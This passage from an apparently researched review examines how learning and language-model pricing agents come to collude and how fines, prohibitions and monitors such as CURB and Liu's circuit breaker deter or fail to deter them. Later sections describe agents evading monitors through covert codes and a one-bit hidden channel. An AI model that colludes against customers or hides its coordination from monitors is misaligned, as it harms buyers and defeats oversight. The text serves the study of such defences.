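Here W is the gap between the highest and lowest profit in a round, m is the average loss per round that the punishment imposes on a defector, and e is the maximum rate at which CURB misclassifies cooperation as defection or the reverse.

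In the standard pricing market, W is about 1 when measured in monopoly profits. If colluders punish a defector by returning to the equilibrium price forever, m is about 0.34, and λ must exceed 2.9 even if CURB makes no mistakes. If the punishment only just cancels the gain from undercutting, λ must exceed roughly 90. Sivachandran and Paleja tested values of λ between 0.05 and 0.5, so the theorem does not cover their experiments.

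The proof also appears to have a gap. Once learning has settled, the deduction is the same for every price, because it depends on the agent's whole pattern of behaviour. Subtracting a constant leaves the ranking of prices unchanged, a point the proof includes. Q-learning chooses the price with the highest estimate, so the deduction would not stop an agent from retaliating. The proof assumes that Q-learning would switch to a better overall policy, but Q-learning compares only individual prices. During training, however, the deduction lowers only the estimates of prices that the agent charges. This could lead the agent to try others, which may be part of why CURB works in practice.

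CURB greatly reduced collusion in experiments. Without it, two Q-learning sellers reached a profit-based collusion index of 0.88. With λ = 0.2, the index fell to 0.003 and prices fell to the equilibrium level, while λ = 0.05 had little effect. With three sellers, λ had to be 0.5 to bring the index near zero. That value also eliminated collusion in a Cournot market, where firms choose quantities and the total determines the price. Deep Q-networks, which replace Q-learning's table with a neural network, also colluded much less at every setting tested. Each condition had 20 runs.

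Neither part of CURB was enough alone. At λ = 0.2, the deduction alone only partly reduced collusion, and the invented experiences alone did little. In a separate test at λ = 0.5, the deduction alone stopped agents from reacting to a rival's forced price cut. However, agents that don't retaliate may still not compete. Sivachandran and Paleja acknowledge that two agents could each keep charging the monopoly price regardless of what the other does and incur no deduction.

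Lopes de Moraes and De Losso do not discuss CURB, but their audit casts doubt on its premise. No agent gains by deviating from a simple penal code, but both agents were playing a best response in only one of the audit's 1,024 pairs, so the theorem would not apply to the other 1,023. Sivachandran and Paleja describe the link between learned collusion and penal codes as a modelling assumption based on the 2020 results of Calvano and colleagues. The audit suggests another reason for CURB's success, which is that the invented rounds give agents the missing evidence that undercutting is profitable. This cannot be the whole explanation, though, because those rounds had little effect without the deduction.

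CURB may also penalise ordinary competition. Tran and Yu calculate that when a rival cuts its price, a seller that maximises only its current profit lowers its own price by 29% to 44% of the rival's cut. The deduction is zero if both sellers charge the equilibrium price in every round, but where costs or demand keep changing, honest sellers would have to keep adjusting to each other and could incur deductions. A seller that installed CURB voluntarily would give up collusive profit, so a regulator or platform would probably have to require it.

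### What language-model agents learn from punishment

Tran and Yu's experiments show that training can teach a language model to respond to future losses. They trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to set prices against a rival that copied the agent's last price. Undercutting this rival wins customers for one round, but the rival matches the lower price in the next. When training credited each action with later profits as well as immediate ones, the agents kept their prices at the monopoly level. When it credited only the current round's profit, they undercut until prices reached the equilibrium. By the same logic, a fine that arrives a round after the offence would have no effect on an agent trained only on immediate rewards.

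The trained agents kept their prices high even when a price cut would have been profitable. Tran and Yu paired each agent with a copy of itself, and both copies kept charging twice their cost. The researchers then duplicated the running market and forced one seller in the duplicate to cut its price by 10%. The other seller did not react, and the cut was profitable. An agent trained under a penalty might similarly keep complying after the penalty ends, but agents that have learned to collude might also ignore a new penalty.

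Agents also earned high profits without reacting to a rival. In one trading market, Qwen3-0.6B agents trained against copies of themselves learned to place orders exactly equal to the asset value shown in their prompt. They earned 1.15 times the competitive profit, about as much as a cartel would. The agents traded in the same way when alone in the market and when training gave no credit for future profits. Penalising retaliation would not affect them, because they did not retaliate. A penalty on their orders or profits could change how they trade, if they tried other orders often enough to find a better one.

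A third experiment shows that what agents learn depends heavily on what they try. Tran and Yu trained agents against a rival that undercut the monopoly price in about half of all rounds. If the agent responded with a price war, the rival stopped undercutting for ten rounds. Early in a session, starting a price war would have earned the agent more than matching the cut, by about one round's competitive profit. None of the nine Qwen3-0.6B agents trained with GRPO learned to start one, and each tried it only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses. Q-learning agents, which try every price, learned to do it in 49 of 50 runs when given 30 times as much experience, but in only one of 50 runs when given the same amount as the Qwen agents.

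The researchers then substituted a price war for one in ten of the language model's responses to an undercut, and trained the model as if it had chosen the war itself. All four agents trained this way learned to start price wars, and did so in 30% to 58% of their own responses. An operator could use the same technique to make colluding agents try competitive prices, so that training can favour competing if it earns more than colluding does after penalties.

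What the agents learned did not transfer reliably. Three of the four started price wars only in situations like those in which Tran and Yu had forced such wars. When paired with copies of themselves, these three settled at a price their training rival had never charged. At that price, they responded to a price cut by matching it once, so the cut was still profitable. An agent that learns to avoid a penalty in a simulated market may therefore still collude in a real market with different prices or partners.

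## What happened when language-model agents were fined or sanctioned?

Language-model agents can respond to a fine without further training, because they read their instructions and a record of earlier rounds before each decision. A fine can deter an agent by making collusion less profitable, in which case the agent should respond to the size of the expected penalty even if nobody calls collusion wrong. An agent can also stop because its instructions forbid collusion, and it should then do so even if no penalty follows.

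Four papers from 2026 tested fines, prohibitions or changes to the market on language-model agents. Fines greatly reduced collusion in two papers and barely affected it in a third. The fourth used no fines, but a plain instruction not to collude lowered prices almost to cost.

### Escalating fines under public rules

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, used a Cournot market, where firms choose quantities instead of prices. Two agents act as firms that can both make the same two products. One product costs a firm 40 per unit to make and the other costs 50, and the cheaper product is different for each firm. The firms can collude by dividing the market, with each making only its cheaper product. Under the demand formula, each firm earns about 1,444 per round in equilibrium and 1,800 if they divide the market completely.

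The researchers ran GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash against copies of themselves and against each other. This produced six pairings, with 15 runs of each under three conditions. In the first, the agents simply maximised profit. In the second, their instructions also prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output, and warned that their decisions might be monitored, but disobedience had no consequences. The third replaced this prohibition with public rules that a program enforced:

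1. The program checks the record of quantities and market shares against fixed thresholds. It looks for firms that change output together, firms whose output stays unusually similar, products that one firm dominates, and firms that concentrate on one product.
2. If the record crosses the thresholds, the program opens a case and issues a warning, which costs the firm nothing.
3. If the pattern continues, the firm pays 35% of its profit for the round, and later 75% or 100%, with a minimum fine of 200.
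4. A firm that persists can face suspension for several rounds, during which it produces nothing.
5. Two consecutive rounds of improvement earn a credit that lowers the fine by one level, and a firm can eventually regain good standing.

Before each round, both agents read a notice with their own status, their rival's status, any fines they had paid and advice on how to recover.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored collusion from 0 to 4, based on how far firm specialisation and product concentration exceeded their equilibrium levels. In equilibrium, a firm devotes about 64% of its output to its cheaper product. A run counts as severe collusion if either firm devotes more than about 84% of its output to one product.

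Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules, 44.4% with the prohibition and 5.6% with enforcement. The average scores were 3.10, 3.02 and 1.82, and enforcement lowered the score in all six pairings. The prohibition had little effect overall, but it lowered the score from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast and raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini.

Agents experienced these sanctions as well as reading about them. Over 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, taking some action in 81 of the runs. At least 34 of those 81 runs ended with only mild collusion. Early sanctions may have worked in these runs, or ordinary competition may also trigger the thresholds. The experiment included no firms known to be competing honestly, so the program's false-alarm rate is unknown.

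It is also unclear which part of the enforcement changed the agents' behaviour. The notices advised firms to diversify across products, which directly lowers the collusion score. Diversifying can also be profitable, because when a rival makes only its own cheaper product, a firm can earn an extra 200 that round by making 20 units of the rival's product too. The agents may therefore have been avoiding fines, following the advice or making a profitable move they had previously overlooked. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe a test that varied separate parts of the system, including how prominent the fines were, but do not report its results.

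### A hidden deduction from profit

Garra tested cost with no norm attached. Two agents running DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 rounds in the standard pricing market. The regulator reduced their profits when prices were high, but nobody told the agents that it existed. They saw only this figure:

observed profit = actual profit − φX

Here φ is the chance of detection. It is zero for the first 24 rounds. After that it is at least 0.02, and it rises when the collusion index has averaged more than 0.2 over the last 25 rounds or has just increased. X is a seller's accumulated damages. Each round, 90% of the earlier damages remain and the regulator adds 15% of the seller's latest overcharge. Garra subtracted the expected fine every round instead of drawing fines at random, so the agents did not have to discover a rare penalty by experience.

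The collusion index fell from 0.569 to 0.080. Garra searched the agents' written plans for words such as "penalty" and "fine" and found no clear sign that they suspected a regulator. Some plans aimed to keep coordination stable at a price of around 1.47, roughly the equilibrium price. These agents apparently still meant to cooperate with their rival, but at a price that happened to be competitive. They had no norm to obey, so obedience to a norm cannot explain the competitive price.

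The deduction was smaller than the break-even penalty at the prices the agents had been charging. Profits in this version of the market are 100 times the figures given earlier, so each seller earns 22.3 per round in equilibrium. At the unregulated average price of 1.73, each would earn 31.2 before the deduction and 26.0 after it. Under Garra's formula, two sellers maximising their joint profit would have charged about 1.65, but the agents averaged 1.51.

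The agents therefore lowered prices further than the break-even calculation requires. One possible reason is that the deduction makes undercutting more attractive, since a seller that cuts its price also reduces its own damages. Chance may also have contributed, because there were only seven runs and three of them ended above the equilibrium price.

A warning that no penalty followed had about two-thirds of the effect. When Garra told agents that a regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained high prices might lead to penalties, the index fell to 0.242. Prices still ended above the equilibrium price in six of the seven runs.

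Wording unrelated to regulation had a larger effect than the penalty. All the results above come from instructions that told agents to avoid actions that undermine profitability. A second set encouraged aggressive experiments and mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. With no regulator, the index was −0.166 under the second set, meaning prices were slightly below equilibrium, compared with 0.569 under the first. An experiment that introduces a fine therefore has to keep the rest of the instructions exactly the same.

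### Fines set by another language model

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that such agents should pass behavioural tests before they are allowed to set prices. Its experiments used a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, in the same pricing market, with 20 runs of 300 rounds per condition. In one experiment, the same model also played a "warden" that could fine the sellers.

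The warden made little difference. The average price fell from 1.669 to 1.641, and the profit gain, measured as in Frick's simulation, fell from 0.442 to 0.393. The 95% margins of error were 0.136 and 0.218, so this difference could easily be due to chance. The warden also had a generally small effect in tests with three sellers and with other instructions for the sellers, and it did not always reduce collusion.

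The fines came to only a few percent of profit. Without the warden, each seller earned about 27.4 per round, 5.1 more than in equilibrium. Competing would therefore have cost a seller about 18% of its profit, so paying the fines was cheaper. A firm that weighed costs would also have ignored this warden. The experiment does not show whether the model would have responded to a fine large enough to make colluding less profitable than competing.

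### Instructions not to collude

Telling the same small model not to collude raised the average price from 1.67 to 1.90, almost the monopoly price, while the profit gain fell from 0.442 to 0.188. The instruction would look successful if only profit were measured, although customers paid more. Adding a warning that fines could be catastrophic for the business raised the price to 1.96, and adding an explanation of how cartels work instead raised it to 2.07. The researchers attribute this to the extra text making the model less rational. They found that similar instructions worked better on GPT-5.4, a more capable model.

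*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports the opposite reaction from GPT-5-mini. Two agents instructed to value future profits charged an average of 2.31, well above the monopoly price of 1.925. When the researchers told them to avoid collusion, without explaining how, the average fell to 1.04. At that price, a seller earns about 0.02 per round, compared with 0.22 in equilibrium. The experiment involved no fine. An agent that weighed costs would have stopped cutting its price near the equilibrium of 1.47.

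This looks like excessive obedience to a norm. But GPT-5-mini agents told to value only the current round charged 1.05 even without the instruction. The model may simply be applying the textbook case of identical products, in which competitive sellers charge roughly what a product costs. Each condition had only five runs. The paper also notes that firms may have no incentive to add such an instruction, and an enforcer may be unable to verify that they have.

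GPT-5 Mini obeyed a ban on collusion in the pricing market but colluded slightly more under the ban in the Cournot market. Complying is easier in a pricing market because an agent can just charge less. In the Cournot market, even a competitive firm makes more of the product it can produce at lower cost, so an agent has to judge how much specialisation counts as collusion. The Cournot ban also included an instruction for agents to maximise their own profit, which may have weakened the ban.

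### Making collusion harder or less profitable

Agents may also stop colluding because they can no longer coordinate or because most of the potential gain is gone. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tested several such changes without any penalty, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and ten runs per condition. A "patient" agent is told to use a discount factor of 0.95, and an "impatient" one is told to use 0, so that only the current round counts.

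| Sellers | Average price | Equilibrium price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 1.47 | 10% |
| Two impatient agents | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0% |
| Two patient agents, one unable to see its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 1.47 | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one using a smaller model | 1.78 | 1.47 | 21% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning agent that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 1.47 | 2% |
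| One patient agent and a Q-learning agent that keeps learning | 1.58 | 1.47 | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% |
| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% |
| Five patient agents | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% |

The last three rows differ from the paper's figures because the paper compares every price with the two-seller equilibrium, which puts five sellers only 3% above the competitive price. Under the demand formula, the equilibrium price falls as sellers join, so five sellers were well above the equilibrium for a market of five, although their prices never settled within 1,000 rounds. Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price for a market of three.

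Differences in patience and information weakened collusion more than differences in model size did. A 32-billion-parameter model paired with a 14-billion-parameter model took more than twice as long to settle, but reached nearly the same price as two copies of the larger model. The larger model held a steady price, and the smaller one gradually learned to follow it.

Pairing a language model with a Q-learning agent prevented stable coordination. The language model kept its price steady to encourage cooperation, then lowered it when the other agent did not respond.

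These effects were less useful with GPT-5-mini. Pairing a patient agent with an impatient one lowered the average price from 2.31 to 2.00, and hiding one agent's view of its rival's prices lowered it to 2.09, but both prices are still above the monopoly price. In these tests, patience is a line in the agent's instructions, so a firm that prefers high prices can choose a patient agent.

Garra removed most of the gain from collusion by adding a third seller that charged random prices between about 1.43 and 1.52. Under the demand formula, the most that each of the other two sellers could gain by colluding fell from about 11.5 per round to 1.7. Their prices in all 14 runs, seven with each set of instructions, ended below the new equilibrium price of 1.39. This was the strongest effect in Garra's study and an example of deterrence by denial. But the lost gains cannot fully explain the effect,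 because both sellers would have earned more at the equilibrium price than at the prices they chose.

### Why the results conflict

The size of the fine explains much of the difference between the experiments. The table compares the fine with the extra profit from collusion, each as a share of what a colluding seller earns. For the Cournot market, the extra profit is what the firms would gain by dividing the market completely. For the other two rows, it is based on the average results without a fine.

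| Experiment | Market and runs per condition | Extra profit from collusion | Fine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Cournot, 90 | 20% | 35%, 75% or 100% in a round with a fine | Severe collusion fell from 50% to 5.6% of runs |
| Garra | Pricing, 7 | 29% | About 17%, deducted every round | Index fell from 0.569 to 0.080 |
| *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* | Pricing, 20 | 18% | A few percent | Profit gain fell from 0.442 to 0.393 |

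The Cournot fines were large enough to deter a calculating firm if they came often enough. At the 35% rate, collusion becomes unprofitable when more than 56% of collusive rounds lead to a fine, and at the 100% rate the threshold is 20%. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give the same break-even condition but do not estimate how likely a fine was. One notice they reproduce shows that fines did not come every round, because a firm still at the 100% rate in round 25 had last paid a fine in round 11.

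Differences between the models explain the conflicting results more plausibly than the type of market alone, since Garra's deduction worked in the same pricing market where the warden failed. The warden experiment used a model with 7 billion parameters that also misunderstood plain instructions, whereas the other two used more capable models. Enforcement also differed. The Cournot program applied fixed thresholds and told agents how to recover, and Garra's formula responded the same way every time. The warden was a language model that chose its own fines, so sellers may have found it harder to learn what triggered them.

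The measures are also not equivalent. The Cournot score depends on which firm makes which product, and a run can score well while prices stay high. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* says that profits stayed above the competitive level in both its own study and the Cournot one. This is doubtful for the Cournot study. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report profits under enforcement of 22 times the equilibrium level, although even complete market division would raise profit by only 25%. They appear to have divided a whole run's profit by the equilibrium profit of a single round.

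### Cost, norm or lost options

Garra's hidden deduction is the best evidence that language-model agents respond to financial costs, because no message accompanied it. GPT-5-mini's near-cost prices are the best evidence that agents can obey a norm at great expense to themselves. The Cournot experiment combined a cost with a norm and also threatened firms with suspension from the market. Suspensions were too rare to explain much of the result directly, but agents may have reacted to the threat.

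Norms and penalties may also reinforce each other. In Cahyono's code-review game, the same penalty reduced collusion much more when a message named the violation. The message may have worked as a prohibition, or it may only have shown the agents which behaviour was losing them points.

Reading an agent's reasoning may not reveal which of these it responded to. In the certification study, researchers altered the small model's internal activations as it generated text, and average prices ranged from 1.49 to 1.77 depending on the alteration. Seven language models then rated how collusive the written reasoning looked, but their ratings did not reliably follow the change in behaviour. So the absence of words such as "fine" from the plans of Garra's agents is only weak evidence about what drove their prices.

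None of the four studies varied the detection probability p and the penalty F independently, so none can show at what point collusion becomes unprofitable. In the Cournot market, the fine rose with repeated violations while the detection thresholds stayed fixed, so the most persistent colluders faced both more fines and larger ones. Garra tested a single setting of the formula. The formula subtracts only the product of probability and damages, so doubling either would affect the agents in the same way. The warden chose when to fine and how much. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* used no penalties.

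The deposit experiment by Liu, Chen and colleagues comes closest to a threshold test on language models. They varied the size of the penalty, but in the full scheme the reward for reporting a partner increased with the penalty.

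## Has a defence built to make covert signalling too costly been shown to work?

Liu's Dynamic Representational Circuit Breaker combines reward suppression with code resets while agents train. The published results do not show that it deters collusion, mainly because the agents in the experiment had nothing to gain from hiding anything.

A record from March 2026 lists one version of the paper, submitted on 7 March, and no journal publication. Liu, the sole author, labels it preliminary.

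### Messages from a fixed codebook

Neural networks can communicate in long lists of numbers that no monitor can read. The circuit breaker restricts them to symbols from a shared codebook with 32 entries, each a list of 64 numbers. An encoder network turns what the sender observes into a list of the same length, and the system transmits the position of the nearest entry. Each message in the experiment is a pair of symbols, such as [4, 5], so there are 1,024 possible messages. *AI Mother Tongue* (Liu, 2025) had used the same kind of codebook to help two agents cooperate.

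A monitor can count these symbols without knowing what they mean. It can also test whether a message predicts the receiver's next action, using eight small networks called observers. In each round the system draws three of them at random, averages their accuracy, and trains them on that round's message and action. Every 100 rounds it replaces one of the eight with an untrained network. Agents can learn what a fixed monitor misses, and Liu expects the rotation to prevent this. The observers' learning rate is ten times that of the agents, so that they can keep up with changes in the code.

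### The collusion score

High rewards combined with unpredictable messages suggest a secret code. The system therefore calculates a collusion score

S = R / (A + 0.1)

where R is the two agents' joint reward and A is the observers' average accuracy, from 0 to 1. The 0.1 keeps the score from exploding when accuracy is close to zero. The system smooths the score over recent rounds, so a brief dip in accuracy has less effect.

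The agents in the experiment earned a joint reward of about 9, which gives a score of 8.2 if the observers are always right. The score rises above 12, Liu's preferred penalty threshold, when the observers' accuracy falls below 0.65 (9/12 − 0.1).

The score also rises when agents simply do well, because reward is in the numerator. If the joint reward were 18, the score would be above 12 even with perfect accuracy. An operator would have to set new thresholds for every task, and Liu proposes calibrating them on the first 50 rounds of training.

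The system has four responses:

1. It moves the threshold for a reset according to the observers' accuracy. The threshold is 18 × (1 − 0.5A).
2. It applies a training penalty of 2.5 × S/12. Training normally reinforces a choice according to how much better it turned out than a second network, the critic, had predicted. The system subtracts the penalty from that difference. It trains the critic on the original reward, so that the critic does not learn to expect the penalty and cancel it out.
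3. It cuts the reward to 0.1 for 15 rounds, along with a penalty that grows as the score rises further above 12. Liu keeps the reward slightly above zero so that the agents do not lose what they have learned about the task. No new suppression can start for 20 rounds afterwards.
4. It replaces the codebook entries with random values and resets the optimiser, the program that adjusts the networks' parameters. This erases the optimiser's record of recent changes, which could otherwise help the agents rebuild the old code. For the next 30 rounds, the system makes the agents choose more randomly.

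The moving threshold works against its stated purpose, which is to stop agents from exploiting periods when the observers' accuracy is low. It is 18 when the observers are always wrong and 9 when they are always right, so it is strictest when there is least reason for suspicion. Agents that steadily earned 10 would score 9.09 and trigger a reset even if the observers predicted every action correctly. At a reward of 9, resets begin when accuracy falls below about 0.63. Penalties begin at almost the same accuracy, although Liu presents resets as the last stage of an escalation.

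### Results over five runs

Liu trained pairs of agents to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the payoffs depended on whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. The pairs trained with no defence, with a single observer that used fixed thresholds, or with the full circuit breaker. Each condition had five pairs, each started from a different random seed.

| Measure | No defence | One fixed observer | Circuit breaker |
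|---|---|---|---|
| Average joint reward, last 300 rounds | 9.007 | 9.037 | 8.996 |
| Cases of accuracy below 0.1, all five runs | Not reported | 45 | 31 |
| Average accuracy, seed 0 | Not reported | 0.858 | 0.938 |
| Lowest accuracy, seed 0 | Not reported | 0.003 | 0.035 |
| Cases of accuracy below 0.5, seed 0 | Not reported | 75 | 14 |

The accuracy figures cover the last 1,000 rounds. Under a much stricter setting, joint reward fell to 5.512, which Liu describes as a collapse of the system. Liu's example of such a setting has a penalty threshold of 3. At that threshold, even agents with perfectly readable messages would be penalised unless their joint reward fell below 3.3, so a drop in reward is not evidence that the system was suppressing a secret code.

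Liu interprets the unchanged reward as a success, because the system is meant to make coordination readable without reducing productivity. On this view, the main evidence is the improvement in observer accuracy. But seed 0, which Liu calls representative, was unusually bad under the fixed observer. Accuracy fell below 0.5 in 166 cases across all five runs, and 75 of those were in seed 0, more than three times the average of the other four. The number of near-total failures started at 45 and fell by only about a third.

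There is also no accuracy figure for pairs without a defence, so nobody can tell whether accuracy dipped under the fixed observer because the agents learned to evade it, as Liu argues, or because messages shift during training anyway.

### Cooperation harms nobody in this game

Cooperation in this game is not collusion, because it harms no customers, competitors or owners. Liu's 2025 paper used almost the same game and treated cooperation as the goal.

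Unlike players in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the agents also have no reason to betray each other, because the training formulas reward them for their joint score. Under the payoffs in the 2026 paper, that score is 6 or 10 if both cooperate, 4 if one defects, and 0 if both defect. Each agent therefore gets a higher reward by cooperating, whatever the other does.

The agents also don't need a secret code. Cooperation is best whether the digit is even or odd, and in the 2025 design the receiver sees the digit and its label as well as the message, so the sender has no private information to pass on. An experiment on covert collusion would need a secret that helps the receiver and that would hurt the agents if they revealed it.

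### Rewards above the stated maximum

The reported rewards do not match the stated payoffs. If half the digits are even, two agents that always cooperate earn an average of (6 + 10)/2 = 8. No other choice earns more, yet all three main groups averaged about 9. An average of 9 would require even digits in three-quarters of rounds.

The payoffs in the 2025 paper fit the reported result much better. Under them, mutual cooperation earns the pair 8 or 10, which averages 9 with a standard deviation of 1. The 2026 paper reports 8.996 ± 1.000 for the circuit breaker. The experiment therefore probably used the 2025 payoffs, and the agents cooperated in nearly every round.

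Liu attributes the standard deviation of 1.000 to the periods of suppressed reward, but rewards alternating between 8 and 10 fully explain it. A run with one 15-round suppression in its last 300 rounds would have a standard deviation of about 2.2. One suppression in any of the five runs would also have lowered the group's average by about 0.09, eight times the difference between the circuit breaker and no defence. Unless the recorded rewards leave out the suppression, the circuit breaker hardly ever suppressed rewards during these rounds.

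### What observer accuracy measures

An observer can predict the receiver's action without understanding the messages if the receiver always does the same thing. Under the 2025 payoffs, rewards so close to 9 mean that defection can have occurred in only about 1% of rounds. An observer that ignored the message and always guessed "cooperate" would be right about 99% of the time. If the agents cooperated as consistently over the last 1,000 rounds as over the last 300, that would be better than the 93.8% accuracy Liu reports for the circuit breaker.

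Observer accuracy close to zero is also a poor sign of secrecy. Liu calls any case below 0.1 a "Deep Deception Event" and interprets it as a perfectly hidden code. But the receiver has only two possible actions, so reversing the answers of an observer that is wrong 99.7% of the time would make them almost always right. A perfectly hidden code would leave the observer guessing, with an accuracy of about one half if both actions were equally common. Near-zero accuracy more likely means that the observer had learned the wrong rule or had not yet adapted to new messages.

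The comparison also favours the pool because its accuracy is an average over three observers, while the fixed observer is scored alone. If one of the three is right and the other two are wrong, average accuracy is 0.33, which does not count as a near-total failure. The pool could therefore have fewer extreme failures even if each of its members were no better than the fixed observer. A fair test would compare the fixed observer with one member of the pool, or the rotating pool with three fixed observers.

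Liu also examined 214,298 messages sent under the circuit breaker. Cooperation always followed the five most common messages. Liu takes this as evidence that the agents had given up complex codes, but those five messages made up only 19% of the sample.

The experiment's design may also have guaranteed the perfect match. In the 2025 design, an agent cooperates if the first symbol of its own message is in the first half of the codebook, and otherwise defects. All five messages start with a symbol from the first half, so the match was inevitable if the 2026 experiment kept that rule and Liu measured the sender's action. If Liu measured the receiver's action, the receiver's almost constant cooperation explains the match.

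### Testing the deterrence inequality

Liu's condition for making collusion unprofitable is

E[R_CC] − (penalty + suppression cost) < E[R_DD]

The left side is the expected reward from mutual cooperation minus the cost of the interventions. The right side is the expected reward from mutual defection. Liu calculates the suppression cost as 15 times the expected reward from competitive play.

The inequality omits the probability of detection. It subtracts the full penalty as if every round of collusion were penalised, so an operator who used it to set a penalty would set it too low.

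The suppression cost is also wrong for this game. It should measure what the colluding agents would have earned during the suppressed rounds. A pair that would otherwise have earned 9 per round loses 15 × 8.9 = 133.5 over 15 rounds of suppression. The calculation instead uses the payoff from competitive play, which here means mutual defection and earns 0, so the result is 15 × 0 = 0.

Even with that correction, suppression alone could not make cooperation worse than defection. Suppressed agents still earn 0.1 per round, while defecting agents earn 0. The agents can also resume cooperating in the 20 rounds when no new suppression can start, which earns them 180. If each cooperative round triggers suppression with probability p, the agents earn

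9/p + 15 × 0.1 + 20 × 9

for each suppression, ignoring discounting. The accompanying penalty has to exceed this total. It is 190.5 if detection is certain and 361.5 if p is 0.05.

Liu leaves the base amount of the penalty undefined. If it were the full joint reward of 9, the penalty could reach about 155 at most, and only if the observers were wrong every time. This calculation leaves out the training penalty and the resets, which can change behaviour without appearing in the reward. They could in principle deter agents even if, by this calculation, carrying on would earn more reward.

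The results provide no evidence that the inequality held. If cooperation had become less rewarding than mutual defection, agents that learned this would have moved towards a reward of 0. Instead, they earned 8.996, and they still earned 5.512 under the strict setting.

Mutual defection is also the wrong comparison because the defence allows agents to cooperate openly. Cooperating with readable messages earns the same 9 as covert cooperation, but without the penalty. Agents therefore gain nothing from secrecy in this game, and any penalty would be enough to deter it. The experiment cannot show whether the circuit breaker would outweigh a positive gain from secrecy.

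### Conflicting significance claims

Liu states in one passage that the fixed observer reduced reward by a statistically significant amount, with a p-value below 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the defence had no effect.) But in the results, average reward was slightly higher with the fixed observer, and the p-value was 0.3517.

Liu also reports a significant difference in reward between the fixed observer and the circuit breaker, with a test statistic of 4.215 and a p-value below 0.001. The average rewards differ by only 0.041. In a note, Liu says the test used the variation between runs, but in the main text, Liu says it used the variation between rounds. Neither produces the reported result. With five runs per group, the variation between runs gives a statistic of about 1.0 and a p-value of about 0.36. The variation between rounds gives a statistic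 of about 0.1.

Liu also tested whether rewards were equivalent with the fixed observer and with no defence, meaning that their averages were within 0.2 of each other. Liu concludes from a p-value of 0.412 that they could not be considered equivalent. But the averages differ by 0.03 and hardly vary between runs, so the reported figures strongly support equivalence.

Liu also found that the circuit breaker shortened periods of covert collusion compared with a defence using fixed thresholds, again with a p-value below 0.001. The paper does not report their length. It also defines these periods as times when reward is high and observer accuracy is below 0.85, so the result depends on the same doubtful measure of secrecy.

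### Limits that Liu acknowledges

The system increased training time by 15% to 22%. It also works only within a narrow range of settings. Liu found that moderately lowering the values used for automatic calibration led to resets before the agents had learned the task. For a period after each reset, neither the agents nor the observers can reliably interpret the messages.

Liu expects the design to suit tasks with a few distinct choices, such as setting a price or selecting a route, better than the continuous control of several robots, because the codebook limits what agents can express. The system also covers only two agents. In larger groups, the monitor would have to identify which agents were coordinating with each other.

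Liu did not test the four responses separately, so it is unclear which are necessary. The change in observer accuracy could come from the pool of observers alone. Liu proposes removing one response at a time in future experiments. Liu also leaves open whether rotating observers prevents evasion or only delays it.

Rare messages were less predictable than common ones. Liu warns that agents could keep their usual messages readable to satisfy the monitor while keeping some ability to signal covertly elsewhere. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become unreliable once people or programs optimise for it. Liu concludes that statistical monitoring alone cannot guarantee safety, and suggests having the observers focus more on rarely used symbols.

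Rare messages can be hard to predict because observers have fewer examples to learn from and because agents send unusual messages while exploring at random, so their unpredictability does not show that the agents used them for this purpose. The reported number of rare-message samples is also doubtful. Liu reports that about 150,000 of the 214,298 samples are messages that each account for less than 0.01% of the total, or at most 21 occurrences. With only 1,024 possible messages, such rare ones could make up no more than about 21,500 samples.

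A small remaining channel could still matter where agents do have a secret. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that agents with shared ways of coordinating can use a very limited channel for the few facts that would do the most harm. For example, one bit is enough to tell a partner whether a confidential takeover bid will go ahead. A defence that makes most messages predictable may therefore reduce the amount of hidden communication much more than it reduces the harm that communication can do.

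## How could a cost-benefit threshold be specified?

Liu's inequality can't be tested as stated because it doesn't specify the chance of detection or the size of the penalty. To make "collusion does not pay" testable, an operator has to commit to numbers in advance and say what evidence would contradict them.

An operator can claim that, after penalties, agents earn less by colluding than by complying (an incentive claim), or that agents trained under the penalty collude in no more than, say, 1% of rounds (a behavioural claim). An incentive claim can be true while agents go on colluding, because training may not lead them to the more profitable strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found one pricing agent that could have raised its profit by 93.7% by changing its pricing rule but had not learned to do so in training. An operator should therefore state both claims.

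### What an operator has to fix

| Element | What to state | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Agents and task | Models, memory, instructions, number of agents, market or job | A result for one model passes for a result about all of them |
| Forbidden behaviour and victim | A rule for classifying a round as collusive, and a measure of harm | Harmless cooperation counts as collusion, or real harm goes unnoticed |
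| Collusive gain | An upper estimate per round, compared with the best permitted behaviour | The most successful colluders remain undeterred |
| Detection and false alarms | The monitor's access, and a confidence interval for each rate | A lucky test makes the monitor look better than it is |
| Penalty | Size and delay, in units that affect the agent | The company pays and the agent's incentives stay the same |
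| Adaptation | How long agents train against the monitor before measurement | The agents learn to evade it after the test |
| Safety margin | A factor for errors that sampling does not cover | Small mistakes in the model make collusion profitable |

The measure of harm has to include the effects on victims, because an average can hide them. In the conference simulated in *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, colluding reviewers displaced 70 honest papers, but the average quality of accepted papers changed by only 0.002.

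The threshold should use an upper estimate of the gain from collusion, because the gain varies between groups of agents. At a 5% detection rate, a penalty of about 0.7 would cancel the average gain in Frick's pricing runs, but deterring the most collusive pairs would require a penalty of 1.4.

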